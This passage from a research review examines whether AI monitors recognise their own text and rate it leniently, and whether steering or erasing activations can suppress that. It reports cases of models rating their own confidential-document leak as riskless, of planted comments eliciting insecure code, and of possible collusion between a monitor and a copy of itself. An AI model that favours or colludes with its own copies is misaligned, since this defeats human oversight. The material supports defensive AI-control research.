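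The entropy gap stops working if the reader is a distinctive character, such as the pirate or the dragon. G. found that such a character's claims depend more on how much less uncertain it is than the *Assistant* when reading the same text. The actual writer's uncertainty matters less. None of the 22 other personas G. tried in place of the Assistant worked as well overall. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant was among the three best comparisons.

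G. proposes that the model is in effect performing a likelihood-ratio test. Asked whether it wrote text x, a model playing character e would compare two explanations, that e wrote it or that the default Assistant did:

log ratio = ln P(x if e wrote it) − ln P(x if the Assistant wrote it)

If the text is a thousand times more probable coming from the pirate than from the Assistant, the log ratio is about 6.9, and a model playing the pirate should claim the text as its own. The proposal also explains why predictability alone isn't enough for a model to claim a text. A memorised line of Shakespeare is very probable under either explanation, so the two terms nearly cancel. This would leave the model undecided, but it was sure that it hadn't written those passages. It may have known who did, since G. found that it could also identify famous human authors from short samples.

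The proposal has a serious gap when the reader is the default Assistant, because the test then compares the Assistant with itself and the log ratio is always 0. G. looked for another standard the Assistant might use, including the base model, and found none that worked. So the proposal is least informative about the default character, which is probably closest to how most monitors run.

G. also says that his evidence is correlational. Despite a long search, he couldn't identify the circuit, the set of internal components that carries out the recognition. His rule for choosing between predictors had a correlation of 0.47 with the claims of readers left out of the fitting, which is respectable but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A pirate's summary also differs from the Assistant's far more than two assistants' summaries differ from each other, so these results may be weak evidence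 of how a monitor would tell a copy's work from a rival model's.

### Information that never reaches the answer

A model's activations can contain more information about authorship than its answers reveal. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models did no better than guessing. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B was right 39% of the time on average, and the other two were right about 49% of the time. The researchers then built a simple classifier from the activations in each model's last layer. The classifier was right 83% of the time for Qwen3, and 66% and 88% of the time for the other two.

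The classifier learned from texts labeled by author, which the models did not have. Its success shows that texts by different authors produce different activations, but not that the model uses the difference. Zhou and colleagues believe that the information gets lost when the model converts its activations into probabilities for words. This can't be the full explanation, because a yes-or-no answer needs very little information, and models routinely put far more complicated facts into words. It seems more likely that these models never learned to connect the difference with the word "me".

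The base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B support this reading. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the model's activations that responds more strongly to its own text than to human text. The response is strongest in layers 4 to 6 of 32, and it occurs even when the prompt doesn't ask about authorship. It also occurs in the base version, which can't recognise its own text. Activity along this direction starts to predict the answer about authorship only in the Instruct version, between layers 14 and 16. Post-training seems to have taught the model to turn a difference it already represented into a claim about itself. The texts that activate the direction most are cheerful and conversational, and those that activate it least are unpleasant or highly technical, so the direction may reflect little more than how closely a text resembles the output that the model's developer rewarded.

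A monitor that does badly on authorship questions may therefore still represent internally whether it wrote a text. This is especially relevant to code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports tests in which five models judged the authorship of single pieces of code from three sets of programming problems. Their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, with their own code and other models' code weighted equally. GPT-5 didn't identify any of 1,668 pieces as its own. These answers show that the models rarely *report* recognising their code, but they can't show whether a classifier trained on the models' activations would do equally badly.

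*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to pick out a model's own news summaries work about equally well at every layer after the first, so there may be no single place to remove the information they rely on. An intervention at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B could change what the model says about authorship while leaving that information intact in earlier layers, where other parts of the network could still use it.

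## Whether recognition is what makes a monitor lenient

Suppressing self-recognition makes a monitor stricter only if recognition was making it lenient. Most of the evidence is about self-preference in judges, which are language models that rate the quality of answers. A judge's preference for its own answer is justified when that answer is better, as a strong model's often is, and harmful when it is worse.

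*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using maths, multiple-choice and programming problems, where answers could be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at pairs with exactly one right answer. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in the maths pairs, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

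The 86% figure matters more for monitoring because monitors are meant to catch bad work. The percentage tended to be higher in more capable models, especially on the maths and multiple-choice problems. Neither figure shows why the model preferred its own answer.

### The case for recognition as the cause

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* is the source of the claim that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng took a thousand articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They showed each model two summaries of an article, one its own, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which was better. The score for each question was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries.

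They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one news collection also raised both recognition and self-preference on the other.

Fine-tuning might raise self-preference for reasons unrelated to recognition. To check, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer "1" every time or at random. All of these fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. The researchers also considered whether the models were just identifying better summaries as their own. They compared summaries written before and after the training, and the judges slightly preferred the earlier ones.

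These controls leave other explanations open. A model that always answers "1" scores about 0.5 on both questions once the researchers average over the two orders, so its scores would match even if recognition and preference were unrelated. Both questions also ask for a "1" or a "2" about the same pair of summaries, and a model trained to give the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which one it prefers. The check on quality shows that training didn't improve the models' writing, but it doesn't rule out the pattern Davidson and colleagues found, where models claim whichever text they like best.

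Panickssery, Bowman and Feng say their experiments can support, but not fully validate, the hypothesis that self-recognition causes self-preference. They distinguish a capability-level version, in which a model that is better at recognising its own text shows stronger self-preference overall, from an example-level version, in which a model prefers a particular text because it recognised that text as its own. Their training experiments address the capability-level version. Their only evidence for the example-level version is a correlation. Before this training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the XSUM summaries it was more confident of having written (rank correlation 0.41).

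A developer who suppresses recognition relies on the example-level version of the claim, that a monitor will judge a given piece of work more strictly if it doesn't recognise the work as its own. The researchers suggested testing this by rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it. Steering the model's activations is another test.

### Text that is easy to predict

A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so a judge that scores predictable text higher will favour its own text whether or not it recognises it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this explanation on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

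They first compared eight judges' choices with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight.

The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, and four of the six they could measure did so more strongly than people. In four of the six, this preference was also about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. If recognition mattered, these four should have favoured their own answers more than equally predictable answers by others, but they did not.

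This is good evidence against recognition as the cause, but only for some weak models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias. They later found the same preference for predictable text in Llama 2 and Llama 3. Those models had written none of the answers, however, so the result can't show whether they would have given their own text an additional advantage.

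If low perplexity is what makes a monitor lenient, suppressing what it says about authorship may not change its ratings. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B's answers about authorship barely correlated with perplexity, so an intervention could change those answers without making the model's own text less predictable to it.

### Questions that are too hard for the judge

A judge that got a question wrong may vote for its own answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to vote again:

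excess = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% when they were paired with the right answer. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42.1% against the same right answer. Only the excess of 23.3 percentage points can be *self*-preference, although it may still have some cause other than recognition.

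Over 37,448 comparisons, the excess accounted for only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The researchers also retested GPT-4 on the kind of news summaries used by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. For XSUM articles where another summary was better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 gave its own summary a probability of 47.2%, compared with about 70% for other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior, and there were only 104 articles where GPT-4's summary was the inferior one.

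On maths problems, the correction reduced measured self-preference by almost 99% on average. That average includes models with a negative excess, which offset positive ones such as the 20 percentage points that remained for Qwen2.5 72B. Larger models generally kept a larger excess, and developers would probably choose a large model as a monitor.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. They counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer by another model when neither answer was its own.

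Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly disfavoured them. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. If recognition causes the nine models' bias against their own answers, suppressing recognition would make them more lenient towards those answers.

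The baseline doesn't correct for a judge's taste, though. It counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. A judge that likes bullet points and often uses them would still seem to favour itself. Yang and colleagues also reduced the bias by 31.5% on average without hiding anything about authorship. They asked the more biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. Part of the bias therefore seems to depend on how a judge reaches its verdict, whether or not it recognises the text.

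### Telling the judge who the author is

Even if the rival explanations are correct, being told who wrote a text can still affect a model's judgment. When Panickssery, Bowman and Feng labeled the summaries by author, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred whichever XSUM summary was labeled as their own, even if the label was wrong. The labels made no clear difference for Llama 2 on XSUM, or for any of the three models on CNN/DailyMail.

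*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with ten recent models and removed style altogether by having each model choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing. All ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale.

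Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time on every criterion. They then labelled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label raised ratings by 0.43 points compared with the other label, and the selection's true source had no measurable effect.

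All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "your own" label, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with its ratings of unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections labelled as its own higher and the others about the same. GPT-5.5 rated its own about the same and the others lower. A follow-up with research proposals found a smaller effect on overall quality, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the opposite effect on feasibility, where proposals labelled as the judge's own scored lower.

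Chae and colleagues take their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. That conclusion seems too strong, because the sentences came from a shared list and the researchers shuffled their order. A judge's own selection was therefore probably not much easier to predict, word by word, than the other selections. The experiment provides little evidence about perplexity in ordinary text.

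The effect of authorship labels shows that a belief about authorship can be enough to shift a monitor's rating. Recognition could have the same effect if it gave the monitor the same belief. But a label is unambiguous, while a model's recognition is often weak or doesn't show up in its answers, so the label's effect is closer to an upper limit on recognition's effect than to an estimate of it.

### Monitors that rate their own actions

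Unlike judges, monitors assess actions for risk, and the action may have come from the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on this, presenting the same code patches (proposed changes to a program) and actions, such as sending emails, in several layouts. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn layout, it appeared as the assistant's last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn layout, the model produced the work and rated it in a single answer.

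GPT-5 rated its own patches, and the researchers ran each project's tests to find out which ones worked. In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn layout and 89% in the same-turn layout, mostly because GPT-5 gave the broken patches higher ratings.

The effect was larger in some of the riskier tests. The researchers planted comments in code files that appeared to come from a project's maintainer and asked for insecure code. They then kept the patches in which a model had complied. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout presented the patch as the monitor's own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large changes toward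 strictness were five to ten times rarer than large changes toward leniency.

Telling a monitor in a new conversation that it had written a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. In the coding tests, a monitor's ratings also barely rose when the researchers presented another model's patch as the monitor's own earlier message. The strong effect in these tests required both that layout and the monitor's own text. In a set of prewritten computer tasks, however, monitors were more lenient under the same layouts even though they hadn't produced the actions, so the monitor's own text isn't always necessary.

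Shared errors don't easily explain this pattern, because GPT-5 could identify its broken patches in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own answers in some way. This is plausible, but the recognition would have to be implicit, since stating the authorship outright had so little effect. Predictability might also be enough to explain the pattern. G. and Lindsey found that models become more certain after predictable text, and that much of this effect is specific to the assistant's messages. A model could therefore be more confident in its own earlier message without representing who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

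A developer may only need to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This avoided most of the problem in these tests and needs no intervention in the model. However, the tests were short, and a monitor that reads a long session might behave differently.

Developers have begun to test for this kind of favouritism themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on self-preference in decision tasks, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on self-preference. The Mythos Preview test told models that Claude had written a transcript. *Section 4b* reports that Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were nearly neutral, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

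*Section 7*, from the same outside summary of the card, describes another test, in which these models tried to tell real user messages from ones they had generated themselves. Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13 above chance, Opus 4.6 0.19 and Mythos Preview 0.35. The models that were better at spotting their own imitations showed less favouritism, the opposite of what the linear relationship in Panickssery, Bowman and Feng would suggest. Four models from one company can't establish a trend, and spotting a fake user message is different from recognising one's own work. But the comparison suggests that improving recognition doesn't have to increase favouritism.

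### Leniency is not collusion

All of these experiments measure unwitting leniency. The judges in the studies of perplexity and hard questions and the models that rated labelled stories had nothing to gain from a particular verdict. Khullar and colleagues add that failures that look like collusion are not proof that the monitor is scheming.

A colluding monitor may rate the work's danger correctly in its own reasoning and then report a lower score. Low perplexity and shared blind spots can't explain this, because the monitor has already identified the problem. Collusion requires a motive to protect the other model, and usually a belief about which model that is. The label experiments come closest to testing collusion because they supply that belief directly, but they don't supply a motive. A small effect in those experiments therefore doesn't rule out a large one in a monitor that has aims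 of its own.

The agents in the METR investigation did have something to gain, but they weren't acting as monitors and didn't rely on style to recognise one another. None of this evidence shows a monitor recognising a copy's work by its style and deliberately letting it through. So the argument for suppressing recognition to guard against collusion is based on reasoning about what a scheming monitor would do.

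### What should happen if recognition disappears

Suppose an intervention removed a monitor's ability to recognise its own text and changed nothing else. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the leniency | Predicted effect of the removal |
|---|---|
| Recognising the particular text | The monitor rates a copy's bad work as strictly as equally bad work by another model |
| Low perplexity | No change, and the monitor stays lenient towards any text it finds predictable |
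| Shared errors | No change, and the monitor misses the same faults whoever the author is |
| Work that really is better | No change, and none is needed |
| A statement of who wrote the work | No change while the statement remains in the prompt |
| Work presented as the monitor's earlier message | Less leniency if the effect depends on implicit recognition, and no change if the layout or predictability is enough |
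| Deliberate collusion | Less leniency only if the monitor can't identify or guess the author in another way |

To test these predictions, a researcher would have the monitor rate bad work by a copy of itself and equally bad work by other models, before and after the intervention. If recognition was the cause, the gap between the ratings should close because the monitor becomes stricter towards the copy alone. If it rates all the work more harshly, the intervention has probably made it stricter in general. A developer could get that effect by lowering the threshold for sending cases to a human.

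The other models' work should also be about as predictable to the monitor as the copy's. Otherwise, an intervention that made the monitor less sensitive to predictability would also close the gap in leniency, and the researcher would wrongly attribute this to the loss of recognition.

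## Steering self-recognition through activations

Steering controls a model's behaviour by changing its activations. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that is associated with a behaviour, such as claiming to have written a text, and then pushes the activations along that direction or removes it from them. A developer could do this to a monitor with very little effort and stop at any time. Researchers have tried it on Meta's Llama models, whose internals anyone can read and alter.

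### Adding a direction and removing one

For every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its own results to it. Mathematically, the list is a vector h, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A steering vector v is a direction in the same space, scaled to length 1. There are two basic operations. The first adds the vector, with a strength α that can be negative:

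h′ = h + αv

The other projects the vector out:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions in h and v. It measures how far h extends in the direction of v, and the subtraction reduces this to zero.

Suppose there are only two dimensions and v = (0.6, 0.8). One text by the model produces the activations (3, 1), and one by another author produces (1, 0.5):

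| Operation | Own text | Other text | Components along v | Gap along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2.6 and 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Adding −2v | (1.8, −0.6) | (−0.2, −1.1) | 0.6 and −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Projecting out v | (1.44, −1.08) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

If the model labels a text "mine" whenever its component along v is above 1.5, it initially labels both texts correctly. After the addition it labels neither "mine", but the gap between them is unchanged, and lowering the threshold by 2 would restore the correct answers. The addition changes only the model's response bias. Projecting out v removes the gap along v and leaves both texts below the threshold, so the model again labels neither "mine". The texts' activations still differ in other directions, so a later layer that uses one of those directions could tell the texts apart.

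Real models are more complicated, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found something close to this constant shift. They steered small models towards personas, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability p of answers that fit the persona. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering added a fixed amount to the log odds:

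ln[p / (1 − p)] after steering = ln[p / (1 − p)] before steering + aα

The constant a depends on the model and the vector. Steering acted like a change in the model's prior belief and did not change the effect of the evidence in the prompt. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data, though the rule failed at large steering strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified model, in which steering reweights each token's probability by an exponential factor. Neither work is about authorship, but if authorship claims follow the same rule, adding a vector would make a model more or less likely to claim texts as its own without making it worse at distinguishing its own texts from others.

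### The self-recognition vector

Ackerman and Panickssery built a steering vector for authorship in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had identified confidently and correctly when shown one text at a time. They then had the model choose between answers such as "Someone else" and "Me" for each text, varying the wording and balancing the order. It chose correctly about 68% of the time. They kept only the pairs where it was right about both texts, which left 290 contrastive prompts. They recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last ten tokens, subtracted the average for human texts from the average for the model's own, and scaled the result to length 1.

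Part of this difference could come from the answer words. To remove that part, the researchers had the model give answers such as "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and "I" or "He", and computed a "nuisance" direction from the differences between them. They then projected this direction out of the authorship vector.

The researchers kept only correct answers, so whenever a text was the model's own, the model was about to claim it. The vector may therefore combine the evidence that a text is the model's own with the decision to say so, and removing the answer words does not separate the two.

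The other authors were also all human, so the vector may point towards AI assistants' writing in general. A vector that separates one AI author from another may be hard to find in this model, which could barely tell its own trimmed texts from other models'. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that a steering vector's reliability depends on how well separated the two sets of activations used to compute it are.

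When Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector at layers 14 to 16 with a strength of 3 to 6, the best settings made the model claim to have written every text, including those by other authors. Subtracting the vector made the model deny having written any of them. Adding it at layer 16 with a strength of 10 was less effective, and the model claimed only about 80% of the human texts, compared with about 35% without steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also describes a limited range of useful strengths. Weak steering had little effect, and strong steering made the output incoherent. At strengths in between, models sometimes corrected themselves.

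To check whether the vector merely represented agreement, the researchers tested it on an unrelated task about recognising people's names. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, while subtracting it had a modest effect at high strength. They suggest that the opposite of "self" in this model is "not self", which overlaps with other kinds of negation.

### Fewer claims without the vector

Even if a steering vector completely controls a model's answer, that doesn't show that the model normally uses the vector to reach it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on two language tasks, including English-to-Spanish translation, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Their steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the change in activations that normally occurs when a model does the task. When scaled down to the natural size, the vectors had little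 effect. A large enough vector can produce the right output without recreating the internal state that usually leads to it.

Ackerman and Panickssery therefore also tested whether the model depends on their vector by projecting it out at layer 16, at the token where the model gives its answer. On three datasets, authorship claims fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who wrote the text. The operation had no effect on the unrelated tasks or on the base model, so the Instruct model seems to use this direction when it claims to have written a text.

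It is much less clear that the model became worse at recognising its texts. Suppose it originally claimed 65% of its own texts and 35% of human ones, or 50% overall. Both of the following outcomes would bring the total down to 27.5%:

| | Own texts claimed | Human texts claimed | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65% | 35% | 0.77 |
| After, if only readiness changed | 40% | 15% | 0.78 |
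| After, if recognition disappeared | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0 |

The overall rate of claims isn't enough to tell these outcomes apart. The experiment shows a large change in response bias, but sensitivity may have stayed the same, fallen, or disappeared entirely.

One of the researchers' sample conversations suggests that some of the knowledge survived steering. They showed the model a reply very much in its own style and asked whether the text sounded like something the model would say. Without steering, the model answered that this was highly likely. With the vector projected out, it answered that the text was "definitely not me", but also called it "a response from a large language model like myself". This is a single example, but a monitor that gave this answer would still have enough information to treat the text as a copy's work.

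Another experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery came closer to measuring sensitivity. They projected the vector out of the texts themselves and counted how often the model became less confident in the correct answer. If the vector carried no information about authorship, this should happen in about half of trials.

| Test | Texts | Less confident in the correct answer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
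| One text at a time | Continuations | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| Pairs | Continuations | 52.9% | 0.119 |
| One text at a time | Answers to questions | 58.1% | 0.0008 |
| Pairs | Answers to questions | 55.9% | 0.002 |

Three of the four results are statistically significant, so the model seems to get some information from this direction. But confidence did not fall in more than 40% of trials, and the percentages don't show how large the changes were. The researchers had not expected a vector based on a few hundred short texts to capture everything about a writing style. A second result also suggests that it captures little. Among the model's own continuations, how strongly a text activated the vector had a correlation of only 0.11 with the probability the model assigned to having written it.

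These are the study's most discouraging figures for a developer who wants to remove recognition. Adding the vector almost fully controls the model's claim of authorship, but removing it from the text leaves most of the evidence in place.

### Colouring a text

Steering at the token where the model answers changes its answer about a text. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to change how the model represents the text itself, which they call "colouring". They added or subtracted the layer-16 vector at every token of the text, in every layer, but did not steer the answer token. Colouring in one direction made the model more likely to claim it had written the text, and colouring in the other direction made it less likely.

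Colouring could also change the model's answer when it had to choose which of two texts it had written. A general tendency to say "mine" wouldn't favour either text, so colouring one of them must have changed how the two compared. The vector therefore affects more than the final answer.

But this adds a false cue to one text and may leave the model's ability to detect real cues unchanged. It worked in the paired test because the researchers treated the two texts differently. If a developer subtracted the vector from everything a monitor read, the monitor's own texts and other texts would all move by the same amount, as in the two-dimensional example, and the difference between them would remain. The monitor might then deny writing any of them and still be able to tell a copy's real work from the harmful examples that the developer had planted as a test. Colouring only the copy's work could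 move it closer to the planted examples, but the developer would need to get the strength right for each text, because too strong a push would itself set the copy's work apart.

### Effects on the model's wider notion of self

The vector influences more than the model's claims of authorship. When Ackerman and Panickssery added it and asked who Optimus Prime was, describing him as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla, the model chose "I am". When they subtracted it and asked who Meta's language model was, the model answered that someone else was. Subtracting the vector at a higher strength made the model choose "Mn" over "Me" as the abbreviation for Maine. Projecting the vector out had none of these effects, so it is the safer operation.

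The vector also seems connected with approval. When the researchers added it at very high strength and asked which AI assistant was best, the model repeated "I am good" over and over. They also found that cheerful, helpful text activates the vector most, so subtracting it might change what a monitor considers good work. These examples come from informal exploration with single prompts, and some effects depended on the order or lettering of the options. The researchers never had the steered model rate any work, so their study doesn't show whether its verdicts would improve or get worse.

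### Steering along an entropy direction

In an appendix to his work on personas, G. describes steering the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct along a direction found without authorship labels. He grouped activations by how uncertain the model would be one token later (its entropy) and took the main direction along which the groups differed. He then added this direction in layers 0 to 28 of the model's 80, at strengths from −4 to 4, where negative values push towards lower entropy. While steering, he had the model judge 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones, and recorded the average probability it gave to "Me".

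| Tokens steered | Strength | Own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| All | −4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only those before the summary | −4 | roughly unchanged | 0.71 |
| Only the summary | −4 or 4 | 0.06 | low |

Steering everything moved the model from claiming nearly every summary to denying nearly every summary. Besides becoming less ready to claim summaries, the model may have lost some of its ability to tell its own from human ones. Under the log-odds rule of Bigelow and colleagues, if steering at strength 4 had only shifted the log odds, the shift that took the model's own summaries from 0.85 to 0.05 would have taken the human ones from 0.16 to about 0.002. G. found about 0.05 for both.

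These are averages over 20 summaries, however, so a single summary with a probability near 1 could produce an average of 0.05. At the other extreme, a pure shift that brought the human summaries to 0.99 would leave the model's own above 0.999, a difference too small for such a test to detect. To separate readiness from discrimination, a researcher would need the probabilities for individual texts, and preferably a strength at which the model still gives both answers.

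The results for different tokens are stranger. Steering only the tokens before the summary (the instructions and other context) made the model claim most of the human summaries as its own. A shift in the model's readiness to claim text would explain this, since the shift would happen before the model read the summary. But it should also have raised the probability of the model claiming its own summaries to about 0.99. G. describes that probability as roughly unchanged, which again suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model became somewhat worse at telling its own summaries from human ones.

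Steering only the summary gave what G. calls a U-shape, although the curve for the model's own summaries peaks in the middle. Pushing in either direction made the model stop claiming its own summaries, and never made it claim a human-written one. If this direction simply measured how much a text looked like the model's own, pushing one way should have increased the claims. It seems more likely that any strong distortion makes the model's writing look unfamiliar to it. That would suppress recognition in a sense, but a monitor also has to understand the text it is judging, and nobody has tested how the distortion affects that.

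G. partly explains why the earlier tokens matter. About 90% of the steering effect came from the part of the direction that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding context. The model seems to build up this average as it reads and use it when it answers.

He also used probes, simple predictors that read a property from activations, to see how well entropy or surprise in the summary predicted the model's claims. Over 100 texts, the best correlation was about 0.58, for a running average of surprise, which accounts for only a third of the variation in claims. G. concludes that recognition draws on several partly redundant signals. This would explain why steering along one direction can have a strong effect even though that direction predicts the model's claims poorly. If so, a developer who projects out any one signal should also expect the others to compensate.

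### Steering self-preference directly

A developer who only wants fairer verdicts could steer the verdicts directly instead of suppressing self-recognition. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Mirror*, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge. They had the judge compare its own summaries of 1,000 XSUM news articles with GPT-3.5's, showing each pair in both orders. They discarded cases where its choice depended on the order. Three models from other families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then voted on which summary was better.

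This produced three groups of verdicts. Self-preference counted as harmful if the judge chose its own summary and the panel chose GPT-3.5's, and as justified if both chose the judge's. In the third group, both chose GPT-3.5's. The researchers repeated the test with labels that told the judge which summary was its own.

They built one kind of vector from the mean difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts. For the other kind, they started from examples where the judge had most strongly favoured its own summary even though it was worse, and adjusted a vector step by step until the judge preferred the other summary. They compared both kinds with DPO fine-tuning on the panel's choices. An ideal method would reverse all the harmful verdicts and no others.

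| Method | Harmful self-preference reversed | Justified self-preference reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Mean difference, with labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised, with labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The paper's main result is the 97% figure, but a judge that always voted for GPT-3.5 would reverse 100% of the harmful verdicts, 100% of the justified ones and none of the rest. The mean-difference vectors come rather close to this. They mostly stopped the judge from voting for itself, whether or not its summary was better. The optimised vector without labels reversed fewer justified cases of self-preference, but it reversed about half of all the verdicts that had been right. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge this instability, and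 suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or may not be linear at all.

DPO corrected only half of the harmful verdicts but did far less damage. The researchers trained it on examples from all three groups, which may have given it an advantage. They also tried a prompt that warned the judge about its bias, and report figures of 0%, 100% and 88% for the three groups in the table's order. The last two figures are probably the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, in which case the warning did very little. If all three were shares of verdicts reversed, the warning would have overturned every justified preference and no harmful one.

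The labels for harmful self-preference are also doubtful. People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 84.7% of them in the justified cases and 90.5% in the cases where the judge and panel had both chosen GPT-3.5's summary. They agreed with only 43.8% in the harmful cases, where the panel had preferred GPT-3.5's summary but the judge had not. Some of the reversals counted towards the 97% may therefore have replaced a reasonable verdict with a worse one.

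None of this tests whether recognition was the cause. Barzdukas and colleagues built their vectors from the judge's verdicts and did not ask the steered judge who had written the summaries. Ackerman and Panickssery asked about authorship but not quality. Applying the authorship vector to a monitor and measuring its verdicts would show whether steering recognition changes them.

Steering might not have much to correct in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the same researchers later worked on *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which warns that interventions may be targeting a judge's uncertainty on hard questions instead of a preference for itself. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on seven kinds of task, though not on news summaries. The model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 30% to 42%. After correcting for hard questions, the researchers found an excess of between −8 and 9 percentage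 points.

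## Erasing authorship information from activations

Concept erasure transforms a model's activations so that a whole class of predictors can no longer recover a given property from them, regardless of which directions encode it. This is a stronger intervention than steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction. A developer might want erasure because Ackerman and Panickssery projected a single direction out of the text's activations and most of the evidence about authorship remained.

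Researchers developed most erasure methods to keep gender or race out of automated decisions, such as screening job applicants. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to erase information about whether a monitor wrote the text it is reading, so the evidence comes from erasing other properties, mostly gender.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call the goal of erasure guarding. Activations guard authorship against a class of predictors if no predictor in that class does better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the commoner answer. Linear guardedness means guarding against linear predictors, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations:

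score = w·x + b

A predictor with w = 0 is constant, because it gives every text the same score.

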